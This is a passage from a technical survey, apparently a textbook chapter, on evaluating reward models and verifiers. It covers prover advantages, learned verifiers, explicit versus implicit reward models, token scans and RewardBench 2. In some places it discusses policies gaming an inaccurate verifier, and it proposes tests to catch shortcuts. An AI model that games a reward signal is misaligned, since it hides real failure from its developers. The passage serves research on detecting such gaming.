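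With a prover of γ = 10, the policy reached 100 percent accuracy within 350 training iterations. Setlur and colleagues report that this was ten times as sample-efficient as training on the outcome alone, which they call ineffective in this task. After 100 iterations, they drew several responses from each policy and counted a success if any contained the target. As the number of responses increased, this success rate rose five times faster for the policy trained with advantages. That policy had learned to write parts of the target, so it had a better chance of completing it in one of several attempts.

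Only provers with γ between 8 and 15 helped. Outside this range, the advantages were close to 0 in most states. Setlur and colleagues explain that a weak prover fails even after a good start, while a strong one succeeds about equally often from any prefix. Their explanation for strong provers matches the three-token example above. A perfect prover on this task could waste five of its ten tokens and still write the target.

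The upper limit of 15 is lower than this explanation suggests, though. If every other token has a weight of 1, a prover with γ = 15 would pick the correct next token about half the time and complete the target in only about 12 percent of its responses, so it would be far from succeeding whatever the prefix. Either the weights differ from those assumed here, or something other than the prover's strength also sets the limit.

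Shaping cannot explain the speedup. *Rewarding Progress* motivates its scores with potentials, but its update credits each token only with its own advantage under the prover. If it also credited the token with all later advantages, their sum would be the final result minus a number fixed before the token was chosen, and the prover would not affect the average update. The method therefore gives up the theorem's guarantee to get a stronger signal at early tokens. Setlur and colleagues instead require that a good prover's advantages vary strongly between the steps the policy takes and not conflict too much with the policy's own advantages.

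Their simplest way to get such a prover is to sample K completions from the policy and keep the best. If a completion succeeds with probability q, the best of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose q is 0.1 after one step and 0.3 after another, a difference of 0.2. With K = 4, the probabilities are 0.34 and 0.76, so the difference grows to 0.42. With K = 32, they are 0.97 and nearly 1, and the difference shrinks to 0.03.

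Setlur and colleagues found a similar pattern on competition mathematics with Google's Gemma models. When they used learned advantages to guide a search, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. A prover with 9 billion parameters helped the 27-billion-parameter policy more than a prover with 27 billion did. In reinforcement learning, adding the learned advantages improved accuracy by more than 6 percent and sample efficiency by a factor of 5 to 6, compared with a learned reward for the final answer alone.

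In the planted-subsequence experiment, Setlur and colleagues estimated each expected result and advantage from more than 100 sampled completions instead of using a learned reward model, so that errors in such a model could not affect the comparison. The experiment is evidence about which scores are worth learning, but it shows little about how accurately a network would learn them.

### A learned verifier for a hidden mapping

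Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) later did train a verifier on a task of this kind, in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*. Their target depends on the prompt. Each prompt has five numbers from 1 to 10, and the response must contain the results of applying 2x + 5 to each number, in order. For example, the target for "1 2 5 3 8" is "7 9 15 11 21". The policy does not receive the formula.

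The reward also depends on how early the response completes the target. Every token before the target is complete earns 0, and the completing token and all later ones earn 1. In one example, the prompt is "3 1 7 2 6" and the response is "11 7 3 11 7 19 9 17 2 5". The first attempt goes wrong at the third token. The second attempt completes the target at the eighth token, so the response earns 3 points out of a possible 6.

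Both the policy and the verifier started from GPT2-xl, the largest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models. The researchers first trained a base policy, which also served as the reference policy, on 200,000 samples from hand-written programs of varying skill. They then trained the verifier on this policy's responses. For a response of H tokens, the verifier takes the whole response as input and outputs one of H + 1 values, which gives the reward and therefore the point at which the target was completed. Because the token rewards switch from 0 to 1 at most once, a binary search can find that point with about log₂ H checks against the rule. A 64-token response takes six checks, so a budget of 1,024 checks is enough to label about 170 responses.

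During policy training, the code converted the verifier's output back into a 0 or 1 for each token. A correct token in an unfinished target therefore got 0, the same as an incorrect one, and no token got a negative score. A check of each token's sign would fail, although the total scores would be exactly right if the verifier always found the completion point. The policy trained for 20,000 iterations with a KL penalty of weight 0.2.

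At a fixed number of checks, the verifier's accuracy first improved as responses became longer. Longer responses from the base policy were more likely to contain the target, so the verifier saw more successes in training. Accuracy then fell, which Setlur and colleagues attribute to the growing number of possible values. They also compared the trained policy with an expert policy that kept only the base policy's successful responses. The trained policy nearly matched the expert until responses became much longer, and they think reward gaming probably caused its later decline.

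They also trained policies on the true reward for comparison, as in the end-to-end test on the counting task. They conclude that the verifier's inaccuracy was the main limit on the policy trained on it at every response length.

The researchers then varied how much the base policy's responses differed in quality, while keeping its average performance about the same. With less variation, the verifier became more accurate on new responses from the base policy. But it was inaccurate on responses from the policy trained against it, which had moved outside the narrow range of the verifier's training data. A developer who measured accuracy only on the base policy's responses would have thought the verifier was improving while the risk of reward gaming grew.

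In this low-variation setting, a policy that imitated the expert's successful responses did better than one trained on the verifier. Setlur and colleagues consider the verifier's loss of accuracy the main reason. They add that reinforcement learning needs the base policy to produce some responses clearly better than its average, and that with little variation there may have been too few.

The paper proves that the verifier's average error on the base policy's responses falls in proportion to the number of labelled responses. Like a test on the base policy's responses, this result can miss errors on other responses. To protect the policy from those errors, the theoretical algorithm keeps every verifier that fits the labels about equally well and trains the policy to do well under the least favourable one. The experiment instead used a single verifier and a KL penalty, so it did not test this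 protection. More labels helped, and the lead over imitation widened when the researchers increased the number of labels and the response length together.

When the rule is known, a developer can measure this loss of accuracy directly. The short program that labelled the base policy's responses can also label the policy's responses at regular points in training. The figure to watch is the share of failed responses that the verifier accepts, as with the Sudoku classifiers.

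A verifier could also learn a shortcut on this task. The hand-written programs tend to fill the rest of the response with padding once the target is complete, so the verifier could learn to detect the start of the padding instead of checking the five numbers. Setlur and colleagues do not report that theirs did, but a developer could test for this before training any policy. After the prompt "1 2 5 3 8", the developer gives the verifier "7 9 15 11 20" followed by padding. The true reward is 0 because the last number should be 21. If the verifier marks the target as complete at the fifth token, it is probably relying on the padding. To test whether the verifier checks each number, the developer can also change each of the five in turn to each of the 29 other non-padding tokens, which takes only 145 responses per prompt.

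## Two kinds of reward model on Hamiltonian cycles

Every learned reward model in the experiments so far produced its score directly. A developer can also get a score by comparing the probabilities that two language models give to the same text. Razin and colleagues first compared the two designs on a task with a known rule, and both did almost perfectly. They then compared them on reworded answers, and one failed.

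An explicit reward model adds a scoring layer to a language model. The language model turns the prompt x and response y into a hidden state h(x, y), which is a long list of numbers, and the layer multiplies it by one learned list of weights u:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

An implicit reward model computes its score without an extra layer, using the log-ratio described earlier, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π is the language model in training and π_ref is usually a copy from before training. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) writes this score as a sum over tokens, so a developer can see whether each token raises or lowers it. A token whose probability rises from 10 to 20 percent adds 0.69β, and one whose probability halves subtracts the same amount.

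Both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same pairwise loss. The implicit model is still a language model, so it can also generate text.

### The cycle experiment

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. Take four vertices, 0 to 3, with edges 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–0 and 0–2. The order "0 1 2 3" is correct, because an edge joins each vertex to the next and the last to the first. The order "0 1 3 2" is wrong, because no edge joins 1 and 3. Eight of the 24 possible orders are correct, and they all trace the same loop, differing only in starting point and direction.

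Checking an order of vertices takes one look-up per step, but nobody knows a fast way to find a cycle in every large graph. Razin and colleagues chose the task because of this difference. Their prompts listed the edges of graphs with ten vertices. A program first placed the edges of one random cycle, then added each remaining possible edge with 20 percent probability. Each prompt came with one correct and one incorrect order of the vertices. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on 1,000 such pairs and tested them on 200 more.

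Both kinds ordered every training pair correctly. On the test pairs, the explicit models averaged 98.0 percent over three runs and the implicit models 99.3 percent. The difference is only two or three pairs out of 200, so it is weak evidence that the implicit kind is better at this task. The implicit models also generated one answer for each training and test graph, and none was a correct cycle. By the rule of three, 1,200 failures put the upper limit on a model's success rate at about 0.25 percent. Other graph sizes, edge probabilities, learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

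A model can reach 99 percent test accuracy without checking the whole cycle. The graphs have 17 of the 45 possible edges on average, so a step in a random order follows an edge about 38 percent of the time. If the incorrect orders were random permutations, a model that checked only the first four steps would find no fault in about 2 percent of them. With those ties counted as half correct, its pairwise accuracy would be 99 percent. A harder test would reverse a stretch of a correct cycle, for example by changing "0 1 2 3" to "0 1 3 2". This replaces only two steps, and the program can confirm that the result is no longer a cycle.

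### Scoring without generating

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can recognise correct answers without learning to produce them. Other researchers had suggested that implicit models lag behind explicit ones because they must learn to do both. The proof multiplies the reference policy's probability of every correct answer by exp(δ / β) and rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. Every correct answer then scores exactly δ above every incorrect one, so the model is a verifier with margin δ. But the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ / β).

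Suppose the reference policy writes a correct cycle once in a million attempts, β is 1 and δ is 4. The new policy's success rate is about 55 times higher, or once in about 18,000 attempts. Although the reward model's pairwise accuracy is 100 percent, 1,200 attempts from the new policy would have a 94 percent chance of containing no correct cycle.

The theorem is less reassuring when β is small. Razin and colleagues used β = 0.01, where a margin of 0.04 gives the same factor of 55 but a margin of 1 gives exp(100), or about 10⁴³. A model that kept a margin of 1 between every correct and every incorrect text would multiply the odds of a correct answer by at least that factor and almost always write a correct cycle. The trained models never wrote one, so either their margins were tiny or they fell short of the strict standard on texts outside the test pairs. The second explanation is more likely,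 since the pairwise loss keeps widening the margins when a rule supplies the labels. Pairwise accuracy covers only the orders that appear in the pairs, and the policy can put its probability on other texts.

### Why the particular tokens matter

The cycle experiment used the same ten vertex numbers in training and testing, so it could not show how the scores would behave with other tokens. To study this, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step changes the score of a new answer. They assumed that the hidden states stay fixed and training updates only the last layer.

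In the counting task, a training pair might prefer 8 to 3 after the context 7. The last layer of an implicit model has a separate row of weights for each token. The training step moves the row for 8 towards the hidden state of the context, moves the row for 3 away from it, and leaves all other rows unchanged. If the vocabulary also contains the words "eight" and "three", but they never occur as answers in training, their probabilities change only through rescaling, which multiplies both by the same factor. The margin between them therefore stays at zero, and pairwise accuracy on such words stays at 50 percent however long training lasts.

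An explicit model uses the same weights u for every token. The same training step changes the score of a new answer by

η × g × h(new) · (h(7, 8) − h(7, 3))

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong preference. If the hidden state after "7 eight" resembles the one after "7 8", the score of "eight" rises too. This depends on the language model having learned that the two mean the same. The theorem makes no promise for an explicit model whose hidden states lack that structure.

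For longer answers, an implicit model's change in score is a sum over all pairs of positions in the old and new answers. Pairs of matching tokens have positive coefficients, but pairs of different tokens can have negative ones, especially if each token is likely where the other occurs. For example, suppose "yes" and "sure" each have a 50 percent probability after the same context. If training prefers "yes" to an answer with almost no probability, the coefficient is +0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "sure". The score of "sure" falls because some of its probability moves to "yes", although both words express agreement.

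Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li (2025) that, under similar assumptions, implicit models can do well on new prompts if the possible answers stay the same. The check on the counting table favours implicit models because it uses new contexts but keeps the same ten digits as continuations.

### Reworded and translated answers

Razin and colleagues tested the argument with prompts that ask whether a language model agrees with a statement. Agreeing was always correct. They wrote four agreeing answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts, this time letting all parameters change. Both kinds ordered every pair of original answers correctly, including those for 40 new prompts.

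The researchers then replaced the answers with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still got every pair right. The implicit models averaged 2.2 percent accuracy on the training prompts and 1.9 percent on the new ones, preferring the wrong answer almost every time. A third kind of reward model, which asks a language model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, also passed.

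The theorem for unseen single tokens predicts 50 percent. The result may have been much lower because of how the paraphrases were worded. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four original disagreeing answers but none of the original agreeing ones. Training probably made "My" less likely as a first word, which would lower the agreeing paraphrases' scores. That would still be a failure caused by tokens, but different paraphrases might have given a less extreme result.

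The results on ordinary preference data were less clear. Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat responses. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then paraphrased or translated the test answers.

| Test answers | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
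| Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models did better on all four chat tests, but both kinds dropped about 7 percentage points when the answers were paraphrased, and the explicit models dropped more than the implicit ones when the answers were translated. These numbers alone do not show that implicit models are more sensitive to a change of wording. Razin and colleagues argue that the original test answers already differ in wording from the training answers, so this sensitivity also explains the gap in the first row. The argument is plausible, but it makes the cause harder to isolate. They ruled out two alternative explanations with one of the six language models. The gap remained when the explicit model used the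 hidden states of all tokens instead of only the last one, and when the implicit model omitted the reference policy.

The two kinds of model differed much more clearly when trained on mathematics. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both scored about 97 percent on new pairs from that collection. But on RewardBench's mathematics problems, which present similar content in a different form, the explicit models scored 98.8 percent and the implicit ones 51.5 percent.

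The implicit models often did better than the explicit models on subjects they had not been trained on. After training on chat, the implicit models averaged 72.0 percent on mathematics and code, against 62.1 percent for the explicit models. After training on mathematics, they scored 74.0 percent on code, against 60.4 percent, though both kinds scored near or below 50 percent on chat. Razin and colleagues did not establish why.

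The advantage does not hold for every change of subject. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports an experiment with Gemma-2B, a small Google model, trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The implicit version did worse than the explicit one on summaries of news articles. It also did worse in a separate chat test with responses from different language models than those in the training data. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, an implicit model with 8 billion parameters averages 55.4, compared with 61.9 and 70.0 for two explicit models of similar size. These models differ in origin and training data, so the results don't show whether the gap comes from how they compute the score.

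### A changed-token test

As a further check, a developer can change the tokens, keep the rule, and record whether each pair's margin keeps its sign. Comparing only the accuracies before and after the change can hide errors, because some pairs may go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. Audits of full-size reward models, such as *Reward Auditor* (2025), also perturb the input, but no program can confirm that the correct answer in those audits is still correct.

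The simplest change is to rename tokens that the model already knows. For Hamiltonian cycles, the developer swaps 3 and 7 throughout the list of edges and both orders, and the correct order remains correct. Renaming would probably reveal little about the models trained by Razin and colleagues, because the vertex numbers in their training graphs were already arranged at random. It is more useful when some tokens have special roles in the training data. It works only if the tokens are interchangeable under the rule, so it fails for counting, where swapping 3 and 7 turns "6 7" into "6 3" and 3 is not the correct token after 6.

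For counting, the developer can reword the continuation instead, such as by scoring "eight" and "three" after 7. The developer needs to recheck the labels after any rewording. Razin and colleagues read 40 of GPT-4.1's paraphrases and found one that had changed the meaning, because the prompt required a specific answer, such as the name of a country.

The margins help explain a failure. If accuracy is about 50 percent and the margins are close to zero, training has probably not affected the new tokens. If accuracy is far below 50 percent and the margins are large, as happens when the sign is reversed, the scores would push a policy towards wrong answers whenever it used the new wording.

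A test on tokens the model has never seen cannot show whether it learned the rule. Suppose a small network learns to score counting sequences from random initial weights, and the developer then renames the digits 0 to 9 as A to J. Nothing in its training indicates that I follows H, so explicit and implicit models would both fail. A language model trained on ordinary text has information about "eight", but whether it passes then depends partly on that earlier training. In the agreement experiment, the hidden states from before reward training were enough to order about 97 percent of the paraphrased pairs in the base models, and all of them in models trained to follow instructions.

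The developer can introduce the new tokens during reward training and hold out only some combinations of them. Each token should then occur as both a correct and an incorrect answer. Under the theorem's assumptions, an implicit model's row of weights for a token changes only when the token is an answer, so including the token in contexts is not enough. A failure on the held-out combinations would then be evidence against the reward model, but a pass would not show how it scores an entirely new token.

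## How full-size reward models are evaluated

Developers train most full-size reward models on human preferences, and no program can decide whether "love" or "freedom" is the better answer to a question about values. A researcher can still use the model to score every possible short answer, as in the counting table. Christian, Kirk and colleagues did this for ten openly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). Nine were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models, in January 2025. The tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters.

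### Every one-token answer

Christian and colleagues used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as the reply. This took about 128,000 scores for a model built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2. The tokens included word fragments, characters from several alphabets, emoji and pieces of computer code.

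The ten models' scores were centered on different values. The average score over the tokens they share ranged from −30.4 in one model, almost nine standard deviations below zero, to +16.6 in another, more than five above zero. Judging tokens by the sign of their raw scores would therefore mark nearly all of them as wrong in the first model and right in the second, although both models were in the top twenty.

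The rankings also differed, even between models from the same developer. A 2-billion-parameter model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. A 3-billion-parameter model scored "freedom" highest and the code fragment ".assertFalse" lowest. Nobody can calculate an error rate from such lists without an answer key, but some scores are clearly faults. The 3-billion-parameter model scored "homosexuals" at −11.3, almost as low as its lowest-scoring token. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear too often in the rejected answers of the training data.

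Replacing "greatest" with "best" in the question hardly changed the ranking. Replacing it with "worst" moved words with a negative meaning up, so the models were using the prompt. A reward model that ignored its context, like the faulty one in the counting example, would have ranked the words the same way for all three questions.

Many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few scored well on both, so one ranking was not simply the reverse of the other. The high scorers on both included "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently invented word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The models also distinguished more finely between words at the end of the sentiment scale that the question asked about. With "greatest", scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the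 ten models. With "worst", the average pattern reversed, though only five models showed the reversal individually. In a toy task, a developer could ask for a token that breaks the rule and expect every correct/incorrect pair to change order. Human preferences don't allow such an exact prediction, because some tokens, such as code fragments, are poor answers to either question.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The link was significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, and after Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, these counts became two, five and eight respectively. They think the preference may come from the language models the reward models were built on. A toy data set can rule out this bias by using every token equally often.

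One study compared reward models' rankings with those from a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. Kendall's τ between the models and the visitors averaged 0.29. This measure is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so, ignoring ties, the models and visitors agreed on about 65 percent of pairs. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78 percent. Some of the disagreement with visitors is not the models' error, because the visitors are not a representative group and they saw pictures and a differently worded question.

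The scan is complete only for one-token answers. The Gemma vocabulary allows about 66 billion two-token answers, so Christian and colleagues searched for longer answers with extreme scores by following the reward model's gradients. In the 2-billion-parameter model, single tokens scored between −9.6 and 4.6, while the search found three-token answers that scored −12.6 and 9.4. A policy that writes longer answers can therefore reach scores well outside the one-token range. Many of the high-scoring answers the search found were ungrammatical.

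### RewardBench 2

Most evaluations use far fewer answers and choose them so that people can agree on which is right. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions from real users. Lambert, whose textbook appears earlier, is a coauthor. The last column gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model that ranked first when the paper appeared.

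| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | How the label was decided | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids invented or wrong facts | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys an exact constraint | A program | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as it should | Written criteria and human review | 96.7 |
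| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | The wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several correct answers | Manual check | 81.2 |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and it succeeds if the right answer scores highest. Random guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. If a model orders each right/wrong pair correctly 80 percent of the time, and its three comparisons are independent, it picks the right answer 51 percent of the time. The actual figure would probably be higher, because the comparisons share the right answer and tend to fail together. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

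Ties tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally correct answers, which pairwise accuracy does not measure. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should score them about the same. Part of the Ties score depends on whether all correct answers rank above all incorrect ones. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Scores of 3 for red, 2.5 for green and 1 for black pass both tests. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 pass only the first, and a policy trained on them would gain more reward by switching from green to red than from black to green. The counting task has no ties, but the Hamiltonian cycle task does.

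The items on precise instructions are the closest to a toy task. Malik and colleagues added a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" to a user's question, and a program checked whether each response obeyed it. They also read every item to check that the obedient response was still a good answer, because no program could judge that.

Reward models scored lowest on these items. Of the 21 leading models in the published table, only six scored above 50 percent. With 160 prompts, the standard error of a score near 50 percent is about 4 points, so small differences in this column mean little. Constraints on letters may be especially difficult because a model processes text as tokens, which usually contain several letters.

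A developer could use the same kind of program to make a harder test by taking a response without the letter u and replacing one word with a synonym that contains a u. The two responses are otherwise nearly identical, and the program confirms that the new one breaks the rule. If the reward model scores them almost equally, it probably chose correctly on other items for reasons unrelated to the rule. Testing a Sudoku classifier on nearly valid grids works the same way.

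### Best-of-N selection and policy training

A benchmark score is useful to a developer if it predicts what happens when the reward model is used. The simplest use is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates N responses, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest.

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model without preference training, wrote 16 responses to each question from seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, and each reward model selected from them. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average result of its selections was 0.87, which accounts for about three quarters of the variation. The Factuality score was the best single predictor. The Focus and Ties scores predicted less well, which Malik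 and colleagues attribute to the seven benchmarks not testing those skills.

They then used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO and a KL penalty of β = 0.05. The language model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before this training. A version trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, reached 60.3, and the best PPO run did slightly better. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce weaker policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all led to results close to 60.3, provided they suited the policy.

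When Malik and colleagues trained a policy with a reward model built from a different starting model, such as Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama, the results fell sharply, and several of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Results also fell when the reward model had learned from a different collection of prompts than the one used in policy training. Rerunning the mismatched reward models with a smaller β did not close the gap. The same reward models were still good at picking from Tulu's own samples, so the trouble probably starts as training moves the policy away from those samples. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished network.

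*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward and found a similar weakness. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted the policy's improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with improvement. The pattern was similar with a different stand-in for the true reward and with a different set of prompts.

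The comparison between reward models can also depend on when the trained policies are measured. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which hides any later decline. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports such a decline in a comparison of policies trained with two generative reward models, which are language models that write their verdicts as text. Both judges had 4 billion parameters and reasoned before answering, but only one had received extra training for the job. On an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players, the policy trained with this specialised judge peaked at 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the other policy stood at 542. The specialised judge therefore looks better if each policy is measured at its best checkpoint, but worse if both are measured at step 460.

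When the judges gave verdicts without reasoning, the specialised judge stayed ahead throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476. In a separate experiment with checkpoints from a judge's training, the most accurate checkpoint did not produce the best policy.

### A stand-in for the true reward

The reward models in these comparisons differ in size, training data and starting model all at once. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model's scores in turn as the true reward and the other nine models' scores as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations.

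For each combination, Wen and colleagues improved a policy with the imperfect reward and, using the same settings, another with the true one. Their measure of success is

(true reward with the imperfect model − true reward at the start) / (true reward with the true model − true reward at the start)

A value of 1 means that the errors caused no loss, 0 means that the policy did not improve, and a negative value means that it got worse. The paper uses this ratio as its measure of "regret", which usually means how much worse a policy does than the best one, although the ratio rises as that gap shrinks.

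Accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.64 for PPO. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy could still produce quite different policies. For each choice of true reward, Wen and colleagues also ranked the nine policies and noted the rank of the one trained with the most accurate reward model. For PPO, the average of 1 divided by that rank was 0.52, close to the 0.5 it would be if that policy always came second.

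These PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a further set of runs, the rank correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a penalty weight of 0.05 and 0.63 with a weight of 0.1. However, the most accurate model was less likely to produce the best policy as the penalty rose. Wen and colleagues suggest that a penalty makes training more predictable but leaves less room for a better reward model to improve the policy.

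The choice of test answers also affected how well accuracy predicted results. Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and PPO results when it compared very good answers with middling ones. PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N does, so the reward model eventually has to compare responses that are mostly better than those in an ordinary test set. Using five answers per prompt instead of two helped a little, raising the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

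Wen and colleagues also tested calibration, which is how closely the probabilities implied by a reward model's margins match how often the model is right. Calibration had almost no relation to the results, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.06, so good calibration is poor evidence that a policy will improve.

This design limits how far the results generalize, because randomly flipped labels mostly produce random errors, the kind that did little lasting harm in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues. In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of flipping labels. Accuracy then predicted best-of-N results less well than it did for models of different sizes trained on the same data.

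*R-Align* (2026) reports lower correlations, from 0.22 to 0.38, between the accuracy of generative reward models on three benchmarks and the results of the policies they trained. On one benchmark, all the models scored between 73 and 76 percent, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation. The paper proposes a stricter score meant to filter out correct verdicts reached by faulty reasoning. This score's correlations were between 0.92 and 0.96, but the comparison included the paper's own models, so the score needs an independent test. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which evaluates how well reward models fit individual users, claims a closer relation to best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks have.

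### Why equal accuracy can give different policies

Wen and colleagues compare their results with a simple model of error. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then a fixed fraction d of any gain in the learned score is real:

d = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

They compute the relation between d and pairwise accuracy numerically, but a standard result for normal variables also gives it directly:

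d = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

When a reward model is 60 percent accurate, about 10 percent of a gain in its score is a gain in true reward. That share rises to 35 percent at 70 percent accuracy, 65 percent at 80 percent and 90 percent at 90 percent. Under these assumptions, optimizing against a poor reward model wastes effort but does no harm, because the true reward still rises whenever the learned score does.

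Some of the experiments matched this. When the model trained on unflipped labels served as the true reward, best-of-N selection with the other models hardly ever lowered it. Stronger selection with nearly every other model did lower the true reward when it came from the model trained with 15 percent of its labels flipped. Combinations with similar accuracy behaved differently in the two cases, so independent noise cannot fully explain the results.

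The counting table shows one way this can happen. After 7, its bad cell gave token 2, which is wrong, a score of 2.5, while the correct token scored 2. If the bad cell held 2.01 or 4 instead, the reward model would still order 89 of the 90 pairs correctly, because accuracy counts errors without measuring their size. With β = 0.25, however, the policy would pick the wrong token about 51 percent of the time if the score were 2.01 and more than 99.9 percent of the time if it were 4.

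Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 theoretical paper by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. A short calculation shows why such a guarantee is hard to get, and why toy tasks are an exception.

Let e be the reward model's average absolute error over the test cases, and let p be the smallest probability with which any possible case occurs in the test. Suppose a policy always picks the answer with the highest learned score. The answer it picks scores at least as high as the truly best one, so the true reward it loses cannot exceed the error on the picked answer plus the error on the best one. Both errors are part of the average, each with a weight of at least p. Therefore

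loss ≤ e / p

In the counting table, each of the 100 cells has a probability of 0.01. The bad cell should hold −2 but holds 2.5, an error of 4.5, so the average error e is 0.045 and the bound is 4.5. The actual loss after 7 is 4, the difference in reward between a correct and a wrong token. If the average error had been below 0.04, the bound would have been below 4, and the policy would have been certain to pick the correct token in every row.

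For two-token answers from the Gemma vocabulary, p is at most one in 66 billion. The average error would have to be below about 0.00000000006 to give the same guarantee, which is too small to measure with any test set. With full responses, most possible answers never occur in the test, so p is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. A KL penalty helps, within the limits described for the Sudoku experiments.

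### Perturbed inputs

A developer can change existing test pairs, rather than add more, and check whether the scores hold up. *Reward Auditor* does this for 26 reward models with ten kinds of change. Five affect the prompt: extra formatting, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. The other five affect the responses: synonyms, added length, structured formatting, translation, and translation combined with added length and formatting.

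For each pair, the method converts the margin into a probability with the logistic function σ, both before and after the change, and subtracts the second probability from the first. The effect size is the average of these differences divided by their standard deviation. To test whether a drop could be due to chance, the method randomly reverses the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one. A correction limits the false alarms from running ten tests on each model.

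On ordinary chat, 22 of the 26 models showed a significant loss of confidence under at least one of the changes. Translating the responses caused a significant loss in all 22, and typing errors in the prompt caused one in 11. Losses were much smaller on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. A high benchmark rank was a poor guide to robustness. The top model on RewardBench 2 had significant losses under six of the ten changes, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scored about 8 points lower on that benchmark, had none.

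Unlike the changed-token test for toy tasks, *Reward Auditor* can detect a loss of confidence before any pair changes order. But it measures only that loss, so a reward model that gave every response the same score would pass, because its preference probability would be 50 percent before and after every change.

To test whether the audit predicts how policies perform, the researchers picked five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. They used each one to train two policies with PPO, one on clean data and one on data with similar changes. GPT-5 then judged the two policies against each other. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk and the win rate of the policy trained on changed data was −0.88.

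This relation is strong, but the study's design made a strong one more likely. Choosing models from the two ends of the range usually raises a correlation, and the policies trained on prompts from the same data set as the audit. The win rate compares each policy only with its counterpart from the same reward model, so it measures how much the changes hurt, not which of the ten reward models gives the best policy.

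### Single steps in tool use

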